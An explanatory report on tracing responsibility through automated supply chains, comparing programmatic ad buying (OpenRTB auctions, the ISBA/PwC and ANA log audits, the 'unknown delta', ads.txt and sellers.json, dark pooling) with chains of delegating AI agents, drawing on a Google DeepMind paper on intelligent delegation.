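# Tracing responsibility through chains of automated intermediaries: advertising technology and AI agents

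## How automated ad buying works and what a chain of AI agents is

In programmatic advertising, software buys and sells ad space, often through an auction that runs while a web page loads. In the 1990s advertisers dealt directly with each website, which was inefficient and hard to scale, according to Deloitte's *Accounting Considerations Related to Adtech Entities’ Revenue Arrangements*, a July 2025 guide for the industry's accountants. Exchanges where software bids for ad space in real time appeared in the early 2000s. The Trade Desk's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report of a large company on the buying side, puts spending on all digital advertising at over $700 billion a year.

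An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as calling software or making purchases, to carry out a task. When one agent gives part of its task to another, and that agent calls on a third company, the arrangement looks much like automated ad buying, because in both cases someone sets off a quick series of automated transactions between firms and never sees most of them. Chains of agents are much newer, whereas the advertising industry has about twenty years of experience with such arrangements, including with efforts to work out afterwards where the money went and who was responsible.

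### One impression, from page load to payment

The unit of the ad trade is the impression, one showing of one ad to one person. Advertisers commonly pay per thousand impressions, though they sometimes pay per click or per sale. At $5 per thousand, a single impression costs half a cent, which is too little to justify a minute of staff time checking it.

In Deloitte's worked example, a car manufacturer (the advertiser) wants to show ads for a fast new model to potential buyers. It may hire an agency to plan the campaign, usually for a fee or a commission. The agency sets up the campaign in a demand-side platform (DSP), software that bids for ad space for advertisers. Before any reader appears, the agency has entered who should see the ad, how much to bid and when. The agency knows the client's budget and aims, and its records are plans, orders and invoices.

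When a reader opens a page, the website's owner, called the publisher, knows which page it is and something about the reader, partly from code on the site and partly from companies that trade in audience data. The publisher can log the visit and the ad space on offer, but does not yet know who will buy the space. It hands the sale to a supply-side platform (SSP), software that offers publishers' ad space to bidders, with instructions such as a minimum price. Many publishers offer the same space through several SSPs at once, which is called header bidding, so one impression can be for sale along several routes.

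An exchange matches bids with offers. Exchanges began as separate marketplaces between DSPs and SSPs, but many SSPs now run auctions themselves, and Deloitte notes that people in the trade sometimes use "exchange" and "SSP" interchangeably. The exchange sends each DSP a bid request, which describes the space and the reader and sets a deadline. *Open RTB API integration*, a technical guide from the ad platform Equativ, gives 120 milliseconds as an example. Equativ always allows bidders less than the full time because its own processing uses some of it.

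A publisher with too little traffic for the exchange to take it on directly can add a step to the route and sell through a reseller, a company that sells ad space it obtained from another seller. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) gives publisher, SSP, reseller, exchange as a typical sequence, and reports that companies often sell and resell an impression through several auctions. The reseller knows whom it bought from and whom it sold to, and it earns the difference between the two prices.

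The bid request has a field for this history. Google's *Bid transparency with the SupplyChain object* describes it as a list of the companies in the direct flow of payment for the space. Index Exchange's *List of supported OpenRTB bid request fields for DSPs* describes a version that lists the sellers in order, ending with the one that sent the request. A flag is 1 if the list reaches all the way back to the source and 0 if it does not. Google can complete a list only if the companies that manage space for smaller publishers give it those publishers' account numbers, called seller IDs. Buyers look up these IDs in public registries of sellers to learn whose they are.

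The DSP compares the request with the car campaign and bids. Its reply also carries identifiers. ReklamStore's *Tech Specs for OpenRTB Demand Partners*, a vendor's guide to the common message format, lists a bid ID that the bidder generates for its own logs and a "seat" ID for the advertiser or agency behind the bid. The two sides are therefore identified to each other mostly by numbers, with the DSP receiving a list of seller accounts and the exchange receiving a seat ID. The Trade Desk, which runs a DSP, connects directly to more than 430 exchanges, SSPs and publishers. It keeps running totals of ads delivered and money spent, and gives clients reports by categories such as website, device and place.

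If the bid wins, the exchange passes on instructions for fetching the ad, and the reader's page displays it. The reader can close the page before the ad appears, so the message standard from IAB Tech Lab (2020), the ad industry's standards body, has separate notices for pending, billable and lost sales. Companies' impression counts can still differ, and The Trade Desk lists disputes over them among its business risks.

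Payment can take months after an auction that lasts milliseconds. According to *Revenue Recognition*, a note in The Trade Desk's accounts, the company invoices clients monthly for what they bought plus a platform fee, generally a percentage of their spending. Clients usually have 30 to 90 days to pay. Some agencies have a sequential liability term, under which they owe The Trade Desk nothing until their advertisers have paid them. Magnite's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report of a large SSP, describes similar timing on the selling side. Magnite generally bills buyers at the end of each month for the full price of the impressions filled, on terms of 75 days or less, and owes sellers that price less its fee. When a buyer fails to pay, Magnite can in some cases reduce what it owes the sellers.

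Vekaria and colleagues explain that payment goes to the holder of the seller ID in the bid request, whichever website displayed the ad. If the ID is the reseller's, the reseller collects the payment, keeps its margin and pays the publisher under their contract. The publisher has only its own count of the ads shown and the money it received. Companies with which it may have no contract hold the records of what the car manufacturer paid for those impressions.

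Ads move along the chain one at a time, but the invoices between companies cover a month of them. Following a single impression therefore requires log-level data, meaning records with one line per event, from more than one company. Access to this data has depended on which companies were willing to share it. In *Notes and AIs AViD Review* (2021), internal Google notes that became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case, staff wrote that several exchanges gave such data to advertisers and agencies. Some first asked for approval from DV360, Google's own DSP, and others might share the data regardless.

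The Trade Desk and Magnite both report in their accounts that they mostly do not sell ad space. Under US accounting rules, a company is the "principal" in a sale if it controls the thing sold before the customer gets it. Otherwise it is an "agent" and reports only its fee as revenue. The Trade Desk generally classes itself as an agent because it is not primarily responsible for delivering the space, carries no risk of unsold stock and has no discretion over the price. Magnite reported 96% of its revenue for the first quarter of 2026 on the same basis, which is how buyers could owe it $1.43 billion when its quarterly revenue was $164 million. Large sums therefore pass through intermediaries that say, for valid accounting reasons, that they never controlled what the buyer bought. This classification determines only how revenue is reported, and a court deciding who must pay for a loss would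 look at contracts and law.

### One task through a chain of agents

With AI agents, the word "principal" has a different and older meaning, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, call the party that hands over a task the delegator and the party that takes it on the delegatee. Either can be a human or an AI. Delegation in their sense transfers authority and responsibility along with the task. In a delegation chain, a principal gives a task to an agent, which gives all or part of it to another, and so on.

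Suppose a traveller asks the assistant on her phone to book three nights at a hotel in Lisbon for under €600, with the option to cancel. She is the principal. She knows what she wants, and her own records will be the conversation and a card statement.

The company that runs the assistant has her whole request, and perhaps her calendar and card details too. In this example, she pays the company a monthly subscription. The assistant could make the booking itself, use a sub-agent from the same company whose abilities it knows, or hire an outside agent that it may or may not have dealt with before. Tomašev and colleagues describe these options and note that they differ in cost and in how much confidence the delegator can have. Here the assistant hires an outside booking agent, and the company that runs the assistant logs the message the assistant sends.

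The booking company receives only that message from the conversation. It knows the city, the dates and the budget, but it knows the room must be cancellable only if the assistant included that condition. It logs the instruction, the search and the choice, and earns a commission from the hotel. To find a room, its agent calls a third company's tool, which lists rates and takes reservations. The tool's operator sees a query and a guest's name under the booking company's account, records the call and charges a small fee. The tool is hardly a delegatee in the full sense, since Tomašev and colleagues normally reserve the term delegation for tasks more complex than a software subroutine would handle. But its operator still has records and a contract, and can make a mistake that costs the traveller money.

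The assistant's company may be limited in what it can find out about the tool. Tomašev and colleagues describe this situation as one in which A delegates to B and B delegates to C. A has a contract with B, and B has one with C, but A has none with C, so only B can use any rights to inspect or complain that it negotiated with C. B may not want A to know who C is. The three may also use different monitoring systems or have agreed on different levels of monitoring, and each link can have its own privacy constraints. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B monitor C and send A a signed report, though A would then rely on B's ability to check C.

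They also describe a hazard that has less to do with visibility. An agent will carry out a range of instructions without scrutiny as long as none triggers a safety rule, so each agent in a long chain can become an "unthinking router". If the assistant shortens "a hotel she can cancel" to "a flexible hotel", every later agent may follow its instructions correctly and the traveller will still get the wrong room. As the chain grows, the outcome moves further from what the person meant, and they doubt that it is feasible or even reasonable to expect her to audit the companies at the far end. They call the result an accountability vacuum.

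### Four things that "accountability" can mean

In the same paper, "transitive accountability" means an arrangement for passing reports up the chain, while elsewhere an agent is "accountable" in that it cannot shift blame to its subcontractors. A chain can have one of these properties without the other. It helps to separate four meanings of "accountability."

*Traceability* means that someone can reconstruct what happened, in what order and on whose authority. *Attribution* means that someone can tie an act to a particular party. *Answerability* means that a party must explain the act and correct what it can. *Liability* means that a party must pay.

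A good trace often stops at an account number or a password, and attribution requires linking it to a person or company. If the booking company lets three contractors share one account with the hotel tool, even a flawless log may not show which contractor's agent made the reservation. Attribution also does not oblige anyone to respond. The traveller may learn which company supplied a wrong rate, write to it, and get no reply because she is not its customer.

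The difference between answering for a mistake and paying for it is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the tool lists a rate as "flexible", meaning that the guest can change the dates but cannot get a refund. The booking agent takes it to mean refundable, and the traveller cancels and loses €480. All the messages are on file, the three companies agree about what happened, and the tool's operator apologises and changes the label. But the assistant's terms exclude purchases from third parties, the booking company promised only to reserve what the tool listed, and the tool's operator supplies its data without any warranty. Unless a court finds a duty outside those contracts, the traveller bears the €480 loss.

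A company can also owe compensation when no one has traced the fault. If the assistant's operator had promised to refund any failed booking, it would owe her the money even if no one worked out which company was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues want a similar arrangement between businesses, in which A recovers its loss from B under their agreement, even if C caused it, and B then pursues C. (An AI agent is not a legal person, so "B" must be the company that runs it.) Under this kind of liability, the injured party can recover its loss even if the trace is poor, though B will want a good trace when it tries to recover from C.

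In advertising, software has traded with software through chains of companies for long enough to show which of the four tend to fail. Some money could not be traced between the buyer's books and the seller's, a gap that auditors call the unknown delta. Buyers could not establish who some sellers were, and some bills were readable to everyone but nobody had to pay them. The most important question is why these failures happened, and whether the same causes are present where AI agents hire other agents. The answer will soon matter inside advertising as well, where companies have begun to offer agents that do the buying. If impressions were hard to trace because each company kept its own logs and had no duty to share them, then a trip booked through three companies has the same problem. If they were hard to trace because an impression sells for half a cent, which makes any single one not worth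 checking, a €480 hotel room may be a good deal easier to trace.

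## What audits of ad spending could and could not trace

Auditors have tried to follow money through ad chains, and the points where they got stuck give some idea of how much private logs and tiny sums each hindered tracing. In January 2018 a committee of ISBA, which represents British advertisers, asked what its members' programmatic supply chains looked like and what the members were getting for their money. ISBA hired the accounting firm PwC, which took about a year to set up a study and another to carry it out. Nobody had mapped the whole process before, according to PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?*, a note based on the views of Sam Tomlinson, the partner who led the work.

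The PwC audit reported in ISBA (2020) included 15 advertisers, among them Tesco, Unilever and British Airways, and 12 publishers, among them the Guardian and the Telegraph. Together they accounted for about £100 million of programmatic spending in a British market of about £2 billion. PwC counted 267 million impressions that these advertisers bought from these publishers between 1 January and 20 March 2020. It then tried to match the DSP's record of each purchase with the SSP's record of the sale, and succeeded for 31 million impressions, or 12%.

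Those 31 million travelled through about 290 distinct supply chains. Pairing 15 advertisers with 12 publishers gives only 180 combinations, so on average each pair had more than one route between them. A separate summary from ISBA (2020) lists more than 1,000 chains, presumably because it includes those in which PwC could match nothing.

### Where each pound went

In the average matched chain, the publisher received 51p of each pound the advertiser spent. On the buying side, the agency took 7p, the DSP took 8p, and other technology, mainly ad serving, audience data and checks on the ads, took 10p. On the selling side, the SSP took 8p and an auction fee accounted for another 1p. Some of the companies paying that fee seemed not to know about it. PwC could not attribute the remaining 15p to anyone.

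PwC called this remainder the unknown delta. It is the difference between the winning bid that the DSP records and the gross revenue that the SSP records for the same impression, where no known fee explains it. If a DSP logs a winning bid of £5 per thousand impressions and the SSP logs gross revenue of £4, the delta is £1. The DSP's fee comes on top of the £5 and the SSP's fee comes out of the £4, so neither is part of the delta. ISBA gives the delta as a share of everything the advertiser spent, which makes it look smaller than it would as a share of the bids. After the buying-side fees, about 75p of the average pound went into bids, and SSPs recorded about 60p of it, leaving about a fifth of the money bid unaccounted for.

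The delta also does not measure fraud or ads that nobody sees. If a bot loads a page, or a reader never scrolls down to an ad, the DSP's and SSP's records of the ad's price can still match exactly, leaving a delta of zero even though the advertiser paid to reach no one. ISBA notes that its study, which concentrated on matched impressions, does not address losses to fraud. Digiday's *'Unknown delta'* distinguished the 34% spent on disclosed fees from the 15% delta, but suggested that publishers' true share was probably lower because the study left out fraud and viewability. That does not follow within the matched sample, because publishers are paid even for ads shown to bots, and the advertiser bears the loss.

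The delta ranged from 0% to 86% across individual supply chains, with most between 2% and 23%. ISBA's average of 51% for publishers weights every chain equally, regardless of how much money it carried, so publishers may not have received half of total spending. ISBA's figures for the twelve individual publishers ranged from 49% to 67%, and the simple average of those figures is 58%.

PwC listed several possible causes of the delta. Gaps in the data had forced it to estimate some figures. DSPs or SSPs might have charged fees that did not appear in the logs. Companies might also have adjusted prices after the auction (one form of this is called bid shading), made financing or other side deals, converted currencies at different rates, or resold the space among themselves. PwC could not say with certainty which of these had occurred. It found that the delta tended to be larger where recorded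 DSP and SSP fees were smaller. Unrecorded fees would produce that pattern, but shares that must add up to 100% often move in opposite directions, and PwC drew no conclusion about causes from it. Tomlinson, who described the industry as "messy, not Machiavellian", ruled out classic ad fraud and guessed that many causes had each contributed a few percent.

These causes would affect the advertiser very differently. An unrecorded fee is money that an intermediary kept. But if a DSP's log recorded the original bid and the DSP ended up charging less, part of the delta is money the advertiser never spent.

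### Why most of the records could not be paired

PwC could calculate the 15% delta only for impressions it had matched. For the other 236 million, or 88%, nobody could tell whether there was a delta at all. The 15% got most of the attention, but Tomlinson regarded the uncertainty about the other 88% of impressions as the more fundamental finding.

PwC needed nine months to get the records it was to match from the technology companies, even though the advertisers, agencies and publishers had all agreed to take part. Nobody was sure who had to give permission for what. As many as four companies might have to approve the release of a single data set covering one part of one chain. Some SSPs would not release data about a publisher's sales until they had asked the DSPs on the other side. In Tomlinson's view, each company was acting rationally but the system as a whole was irrational, because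 advertisers and publishers should be able to get their own data within days.

The records were also hard to compare. One log gave the time in milliseconds, another in microseconds, and a third used the form 11.01.20, which could mean 11 January or 1 November. Some amounts were in pounds and others in dollars. One example in ISBA's report is rounded to the nearest penny and another has nineteen decimal places. A log that keeps whole pence has to record a half-penny impression as either zero or one penny. Revenue columns had names such as "AdeCPM", "net_revenue" and "EstimatedBackfillRevenue", and auditors had to work out which fees each company had already deducted. The contracts did not always help, because some between publishers and SSPs used "gross" and "net" revenue without defining them.

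Some companies had also kept only totals. If a DSP reports that an advertiser spent £1,000 on a site in a week and the SSP reports £850, an auditor cannot tell from the totals which impressions account for the £150 difference, or even whether both companies counted the same ones.

The immediate obstacles were permissions and formats, but the low value of an impression seems to have given no one much reason to remove them. At £5 per thousand, 31 million impressions would cost about £155,000, and a 15% delta on that is roughly £23,000. No single advertiser would pay for a two-year investigation to find that amount. ISBA admits that the study cost many times what its 15 advertisers had put in. Publishers already had contractual rights to audit their SSPs, but ISBA found that they rarely used them.

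### The 2022 repeat

After the first study, trade bodies for advertisers, publishers, agencies and technology companies formed a taskforce to fix the data problems. The taskforce produced a toolkit, described by the law firm Wiggin, that included a standard Audit Permission Letter. A company could use the letter to approve an audit on agreed terms instead of negotiating each request from the beginning. The toolkit also had a standard list of data fields, so that DSPs and SSPs would hand over the same items in comparable form. ISBA and PwC ran a second study to test the toolkit, according to *ISBA’s second study of programmatic supply chain finds significant increases* (2023) from the publishers' association AOP.

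The toolkit worked, judging by the first study's measures. ISBA's *Second Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* reports a match rate of 58% and an unknown delta of 3%, and the work took nine months, compared with 18 for the first study. Tomlinson told AdExchanger, in *Ad tech is actually doing better on programmatic transparency per ISBA report*, that five months should be achievable.

PwC changed its method between the two audits, so the 3% is not directly comparable with the 15% reported in 2020, although many accounts compare them. Birmingham (2023), in *‘Unknown delta’*, reports that ISBA restated some of the older results to allow a direct comparison. Under the new method, the 2020 delta was 17%, and publishers had received 57% of spending rather than the 51% first published.

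| | First study (2020) | Second study (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | 15 | 11 |
| Publishers | 12 | 10 |
| Impressions that could in principle be matched | 267 million | about 104 million |
| Impressions matched | 31 million | 61 million |
| Match rate | 12% | 58% |
| Publishers' share of spending | 57% (restated) | 65% |
| Unknown delta | 17% (restated) | 3% |
| Everything else, mostly fees | 26% | 32% |

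The ad fraud researcher Augustine Fou, a critic of the second study, pointed out that PwC had analysed 1.3 billion impressions but matched only 61 million of them from end to end. He put this at 4% and concluded that 96% could not be matched. The correct figures are about 4.7% and 95%, but the difference hardly affects his point.

An auditor can match an impression only if the study includes both the buyer's and the publisher's records. In PwC's 2020 study, 19% of the advertisers' impressions had gone to participating publishers, so PwC had no publisher records for the other 81%. In the second study, about 104 million of the 1.3 billion impressions (8%) were matchable. PwC matched 61 million of those and failed to match about 43 million. The remaining 1.2 billion (92%) could not be matched, presumably for the same reason as in 2020.

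Fou's figure therefore fairly describes how little of the advertisers' buying PwC traced, but it is a poor measure of how often tracing failed. Tracing failed for about 41% of the impressions PwC could have matched, which is still high for large companies that had agreed to cooperate. The study provides no evidence about whether the records for the 1.2 billion were good or bad.

### Recovered money or better records

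In *UK programmatic audit suggests improvements in online advertising transparency*, O'Brien argued on ISBA's behalf that the repeat audit showed programmatic spending "can be accountable". The fall in the delta from 17% to 3% could mean that intermediaries had stopped keeping money they could not account for, or that the money had moved in much the same way all along and PwC could now trace it. Ari Paparo, who hosts an advertising podcast, thought it very questionable whether the business had changed or only the method of studying it.

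The new calculation method alone does not seem to explain the fall, because applying it to the 2020 results raised the delta. But the recalculated results still lacked the logs that PwC never received in 2020. For the second study, PwC had log files in a more standard form from all the participating technology companies, so it presumably had to estimate much less.

The other lines of the breakdown also do not show why the delta, the share of spending that could not be traced, fell. It fell by 14 percentage points, while the publishers' share rose by 8 and everything else by 6. If the categories stayed the same, some of what had been unknown in 2020 probably turned up as identifiable fees. The rise in the publishers' share may not be recovered money, because the companies were not all the same as before and advertisers had been moving towards private marketplaces, where a publisher sells to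 invited buyers. The investor Eric Franchi thought this shift alone could account for a swing of ten points. In the second study, the delta averaged 1% in private marketplaces and 3% in open ones.

All the participants in both studies volunteered, and the first report describes its participants as the most premium part of the market. The Drum (2023) observed that less scrupulous companies were unlikely to opt in to such an audit, so both deltas are probably too low as estimates for the wider market. It is harder to tell how this affects the comparison between them. If the same sort of company volunteered each time, the fall could be real even though neither level is typical. By 2022, though, the companies knew exactly what PwC would measure. An ISBA spokesperson also told Birmingham that the 3% was possible only with "excessive support" from PwC's specialists to the technology companies,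 and that ISBA would not expect the rest of the market to match it. ISBA declined to say how widely the delta varied around its average in the second study, so some chains could still have had a large one.

Each study's sample was also selective, because PwC could calculate the delta only for matched impressions. If the missing money had been concentrated in the unmatched impressions, raising the match rate from 12% to 58% should have brought some of them into the sample and increased the delta. Instead, the delta fell, which is some reason to think that, at least among premium companies, poor records were mostly not a sign of missing money.

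### American advertisers and their logs

The best evidence on this question comes from the United States, where ISBA's counterpart, the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), invited bids for a similar study in April 2021. ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) covers $123 million of spending and 35.5 billion impressions between September 2022 and January 2023. ANA divided 21 advertisers between two technology platforms that collected and matched their logs. On TAG TrustNet, an industry service for reconciling log-level data, the DSP and SSP records agreed and the unknown delta was zero, while on the other platform it was 17%.

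According to a footnote in an appendix, this happened because the two platforms had used different methods to link the records of DSPs, SSPs and the companies that check ad quality. ANA then used only TAG TrustNet's data for its breakdown of transaction costs, and told advertisers that the delta came from missing data, not missing money.

The contrast suggests that much of an unknown delta can come from how the auditor joins the records, but ANA's conclusion goes further than that. The two platforms handled different advertisers, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. The calculation of SSP costs also left out impressions that had no exact match or whose SSP fee was confidential under the SSP's contract with the publisher. A delta of zero is reassuring about the remaining impressions, but it does not show what happened to the excluded ones, and a company that wanted to hide a margin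 would have had a strong reason to keep its records among those excluded. ANA checked one platform's costs against the other's and found most of them within one percentage point. The exceptions were SSP costs, which differed by two points, and the revenue of publishers and other sellers, where a missing 17% would be most likely to show. ANA gives no figure for the difference in seller revenue.

The fall in Britain was probably due more to better records than to recovered money, but none of these studies rules out that both contributed. Separating the two would require complete logs of the 2020 transactions, which may no longer exist.

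The American study also shows how hard it was for advertisers to get records of their own purchases. Sixty-seven ANA members wanted to take part, 44 completed the legal work, and only 21 had their data included in the study. ANA attributes the loss of the other 46 to legal and other hurdles in getting logs from DSPs, SSPs and verification companies. The Trade Desk, Amazon and Yahoo declined to take part as DSPs. Google's DSP was not an active participant either, but ANA could get its logs directly from the advertisers or their agencies. Twelve of the 19 technology companies ANA approached supplied data.

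ANA had also hired the investigations firm Kroll to interview people in the trade, and Kroll attributed part of the difficulty to the contracts. Each company generally has a contract only with the next one in the chain: the advertiser with its agency, the agency with the DSP, the DSP with the SSP, and the SSP with the publisher. The advertiser therefore usually has no right even to know the terms of the later contracts. Tomašev and colleagues worry about the same arrangement when A delegates to B and B to C, and in advertising the chain can be two links longer.

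Buyers share some of the blame. Several of Kroll's interviewees insisted that buyers could have full transparency if they asked for their log files, but Kroll found that many buyers did not know what log files were. The files are enormous, expensive to store and unreadable without some training in data science. In a separate ANA survey, 41% of advertisers said they used log-level data, 29% said they did not, and 30% did not know. Advertisers that can see where their money goes may have to act on what they find, and some advertisers had avoided bringing their ad buying in-house because, as one interviewee put it, they "don't want the liability".

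Access has improved since then. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2024), one of a series of reports that followed the study, still included data from only 21 advertisers, although more than 70 had expressed interest. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) reports that 21 of 39 participating companies had access in mid-2025, 35 of 54 at the end of that year, and 66 of 86 in the first quarter of 2026. That last figure is 77%, up from 31% in 2023.

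The two percentages measure slightly different things, because the 67 companies in 2023 had only expressed interest, while the 86 in 2026 had asked their suppliers for logs. A fairer 2023 baseline might be the 44 companies that had completed the legal work, 48% of which submitted their data. ANA also counts a company among the 66 only if its suppliers let it use the logs for the benchmark, so a few more may have had access for their own purposes. Access appears to have improved whichever 2023 group is used. Still, in 2026 about a quarter of the large advertisers that formally asked for records of their own spending did not have them in a form they could share.

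### A neutral party to match the records

TAG TrustNet is the industry's attempt to make this kind of matching routine. The Trustworthy Accountability Group, a certification body that ANA founded with two other trade associations, launched it with the technology company Fiducia. The service collects logs from DSPs, SSPs and verification companies and converts them to a common format. According to Fiducia's *ANA Industry Benchmark Glossary of Key Terms*, the service then matches the log lines using identifiers such as those in the OpenRTB messages that buyers and sellers exchange during the auction. This produces a single record of each impression, which all the companies involved are supposed to accept as correct.

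Its requirements seem to address what went wrong in 2020. Each supplier must be a verified legal entity with a recognised ID. It must commit by contract to give ongoing log access to any advertiser or publisher that asks, which would remove the need for rounds of permissions. The logs must contain specified fields, including financial ones, and an identifier that allows an exact match. ANA reports that when companies supply their logs, the match rate between those logs is over 99%. This figure is not comparable with PwC's 58%, because the volume of data in scope depends on when each feed starts and stops and on which campaigns the companies have set up for analysis. But it suggests that matching is fairly easy once the records exist and share an identifier.

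In Birmingham's article, one Australian publisher also asked for a shared identifier, arguing that open marketplaces would otherwise remain opaque. Australia's competition regulator had proposed a transaction ID of this kind. Some of the dominant companies were reportedly resisting it, and the local branch of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, said it might affect privacy.

TAG TrustNet is neutral in that it neither buys nor sells ads, but it has a stake in what the audits find. Its business is reconciling logs, its own method produced the delta of zero, and it then did the analysis for the report that adopted that result. Having an outside auditor run a second method on the same logs would be a useful check.

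Regulation may give auditors another source of data. TAG TrustNet designed its log requirements to align with the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on the conduct of the largest platforms. Google's *Price data and transparency* describes records with one row per billable ad for traffic in the European Economic Area. Each row can include the gross revenue from the auction, Google's fee on the selling side and what the publisher received, the figures PwC spent months trying to assemble. But Google redacts or leaves out some of the data, and if a party has not consented to disclosure, Google may provide only totals, which would leave an auditor with one of the same problems as in 2020.

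### What the quarterly benchmark can detect

ANA now publishes its benchmark every quarter. In the edition for the second quarter of 2026, published on 6 August, ANA (2026) found that 45.1% of spending went to what it calls TrueImpressions. These are ads that verification companies could measure, that met a minimum visibility standard, and that were not shown to bots or on sites built mainly to carry ads. This was the highest share so far, up from 36% in the 2023 study. Fees took 27.2%, and the remaining 27.7% went on ads that failed one of the tests.

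The rising figure measures the quality of what advertisers bought, so it does not show that the unknown delta shrank. The largest source of loss is also a gap in the records, because it consists of ads that the verification companies could not measure. These ads took 22.7% of spending among the weaker half of advertisers and 10.4% among the stronger half. People may have seen many of them.

An unknown delta is a disagreement between a DSP and an SSP about money, so the benchmark could detect one only by comparing independent figures from each. ANA builds its cost breakdown by reconciling the logs of DSPs with those of ad verification companies, according to the report for the first quarter of 2026 and ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* for the first quarter of 2025. A verification company knows whether the ad was on the screen and whether the viewer was a person, but not what the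 SSP received.

The published figures have no category for a delta either. Among the weaker half of advertisers in the first quarter of 2026, DSP costs were 17.7% of spending, SSP costs 11.8% and seller revenue 70.5%. These add up to exactly 100%, as do the figures for the stronger half. If a DSP logs a payment of $100, and the SSP records receiving $90, takes a fee of $12 and passes on $78, a full audit would show a delta of $10. A breakdown that starts with the DSP's $100 and subtracts only the known fee would show seller revenue of $88, which wrongly includes the missing $10. ANA does report SSP fees, so the benchmark must use some information from the selling side, and TAG TrustNet can match DSP records with SSP records where it has both. But the benchmark doesn't show whether the delta is 0%, 3% or 17%.

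Another limit is that ANA traces payments only as far as the seller, as its label "seller revenue" indicates. The seller may be a reseller that still has to pay a publisher, or a website posing as a better one, so the DSP's and SSP's logs can match to the cent even when the payment went to the wrong party. The ISBA and PwC study, by contrast, included publishers who could confirm what they were paid.

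## Declared and verified identity of sellers in the ad supply chain

Until 2017, a fraudster could easily sell ad space on a worthless site by putting a better site's address, such as a well-known newspaper's, in the bid request. This is called domain spoofing. Buyers had no way to check the address, according to Vekaria and colleagues, and sales of counterfeit space were widespread.

IAB Tech Lab responded with three kinds of declaration, in which publishers and platforms list the companies they deal with so that buyers can compare the lists. It also proposed that companies sign their messages cryptographically. The declarations made simple spoofing harder, but their reliability depends on the companies that fill them in. Signatures solve only part of that problem.

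### Three declarations

Ads.txt (the "ads" stands for authorised digital sellers) is a text file that a publisher places on its website. Each line authorises one account to sell the site's ad space. In the line `adx.example, 7731, DIRECT`, the first field is the ad platform's domain, the second is the account number the platform issued, and the third is the publisher's relationship to the account. DIRECT means the publisher controls the account, and RESELLER means the publisher has authorised another company to sell the space. An optional fourth field gives the platform's ID with a certification body.

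Each exchange or SSP publishes its side of the same information in a sellers.json file, which lists every account it may pay. Each entry gives the account number, the holder's name and domain, and a type. The type is PUBLISHER if the holder sells its own ad space, INTERMEDIARY if it sells other companies' space, and BOTH if it does both. A DIRECT line in a publisher's ads.txt should therefore match a PUBLISHER entry with the same account number. The standard lets platforms mark an entry confidential and leave out the name and domain.

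The SupplyChain object in each bid request lists the sellers and includes a flag showing whether the list is complete. Each seller has a "node", which gives a platform's domain, the seller's account number on that platform, and a marker, "hp", which is 1 if the company handles payment. In an example from Equativ, a reseller copies the first node from the request it received and adds its own after it.

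### The buyer's check

Suppose that localpaper.example sells its space through ssp.example, which resells it through adx.example. The DSP receives a request from adx.example for space on localpaper.example. The SupplyChain object has two nodes, account 204 at ssp.example and account 88 at adx.example. The check that Vekaria and colleagues describe would go as follows:

1. The DSP looks up account 88 in the sellers.json of adx.example and finds that it belongs to ssp.example, an INTERMEDIARY.
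2. It looks up account 204 in the sellers.json of ssp.example and finds localpaper.example, a PUBLISHER. In a longer chain it would repeat this step for each earlier seller.
3. It reads the ads.txt of localpaper.example and looks for both accounts, 204 as DIRECT and 88 as RESELLER.

If anything is missing or inconsistent, the DSP can decline to bid. A spoofer that writes localpaper.example in a request but sells through its own account, number 900, fails the third step because the newspaper never authorised account 900. The spoofer could use the newspaper's account number instead, but then the newspaper would get the money.

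### A borrowed account that passes

The check can miss misuse of an account when the account's owner cooperates. In an example from Vekaria and colleagues, an exchange vets sportsnews.example and then issues its owner an account number, 7731. The owner also has a legitimate subsidiary, nbanews.example, which uses the same account. The owner then shares the number, for a cut of the revenue, with fakesportsnews.example, an unrelated, low-quality site that the exchange would never have accepted directly. All three sites put `adx.example, 7731, DIRECT` in their ads.txt files.

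| Site in the bid request | Does its ads.txt authorise account 7731? | Is account 7731 in the exchange's sellers.json? | Is this the domain registered for the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sportsnews.example | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| nbanews.example | Yes | Yes | No |
| fakesportsnews.example | Yes | Yes | No |

The low-quality site passes the basic checks, so a DSP will assume that the exchange has vetted it. A stricter DSP could compare the site's domain with the one registered for the account and reject any mismatch. But it would also reject nbanews.example, the honest subsidiary, whose row in the table is identical to the impostor's. The only false word is DIRECT in the impostor's ads.txt, since that site does not control the account, and a buyer cannot discover this from either file.

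Honest sharing of this kind is common. When IAB Tech Lab updated ads.txt in 2022, it used the example of Hearst, the publisher that owns the Connecticut Post and the Houston Chronicle. Both papers' files list the exchange OpenX as direct, according to MediaPost's *IAB Tech Lab Updates Ads.txt* (2022).

The update tried to separate the two cases with a new value, OWNERDOMAIN, where a site names the business that owns it. The *Ads.txt 1.1 Implementation Guide* (2022) explains that buyers can connect this value with the domain in the platform's sellers.json. The subsidiary can now declare that sportsnews.example owns it, and a DSP can accept the mismatch. But the impostor can write the same line in its own file. Detecting the false claim would require the supposed owner to publish a list of its sites, or the exchange to ask the owner directly.

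Sharing one account among several websites is called pooling, and it becomes dark pooling when the sites are unrelated, so that buyers cannot tell whose ad space they are buying. Dark pooling doesn't always need a private deal between publishers. Some intermediaries sell many small publishers' space under one account of their own, according to *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2024), a study of whether warning companies about dark pools gets them to act. A bad site in such a pool can also put a better site's address in its bid requests. If both sites have authorised the intermediary's account, the false domain looks right.

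### How much pooling researchers have found

Vekaria and colleagues first looked for pooling in the declarations themselves. In February 2022 they collected ads.txt files from about 20,000 of the 100,000 most popular websites and found about 79,000 pools, each a group of sites that listed the same account number. The pools had 70 sites on average, and the largest had nearly 9,000. About 8,700 of the pools included at least one of 669 misinformation sites that the researchers had selected from existing lists.

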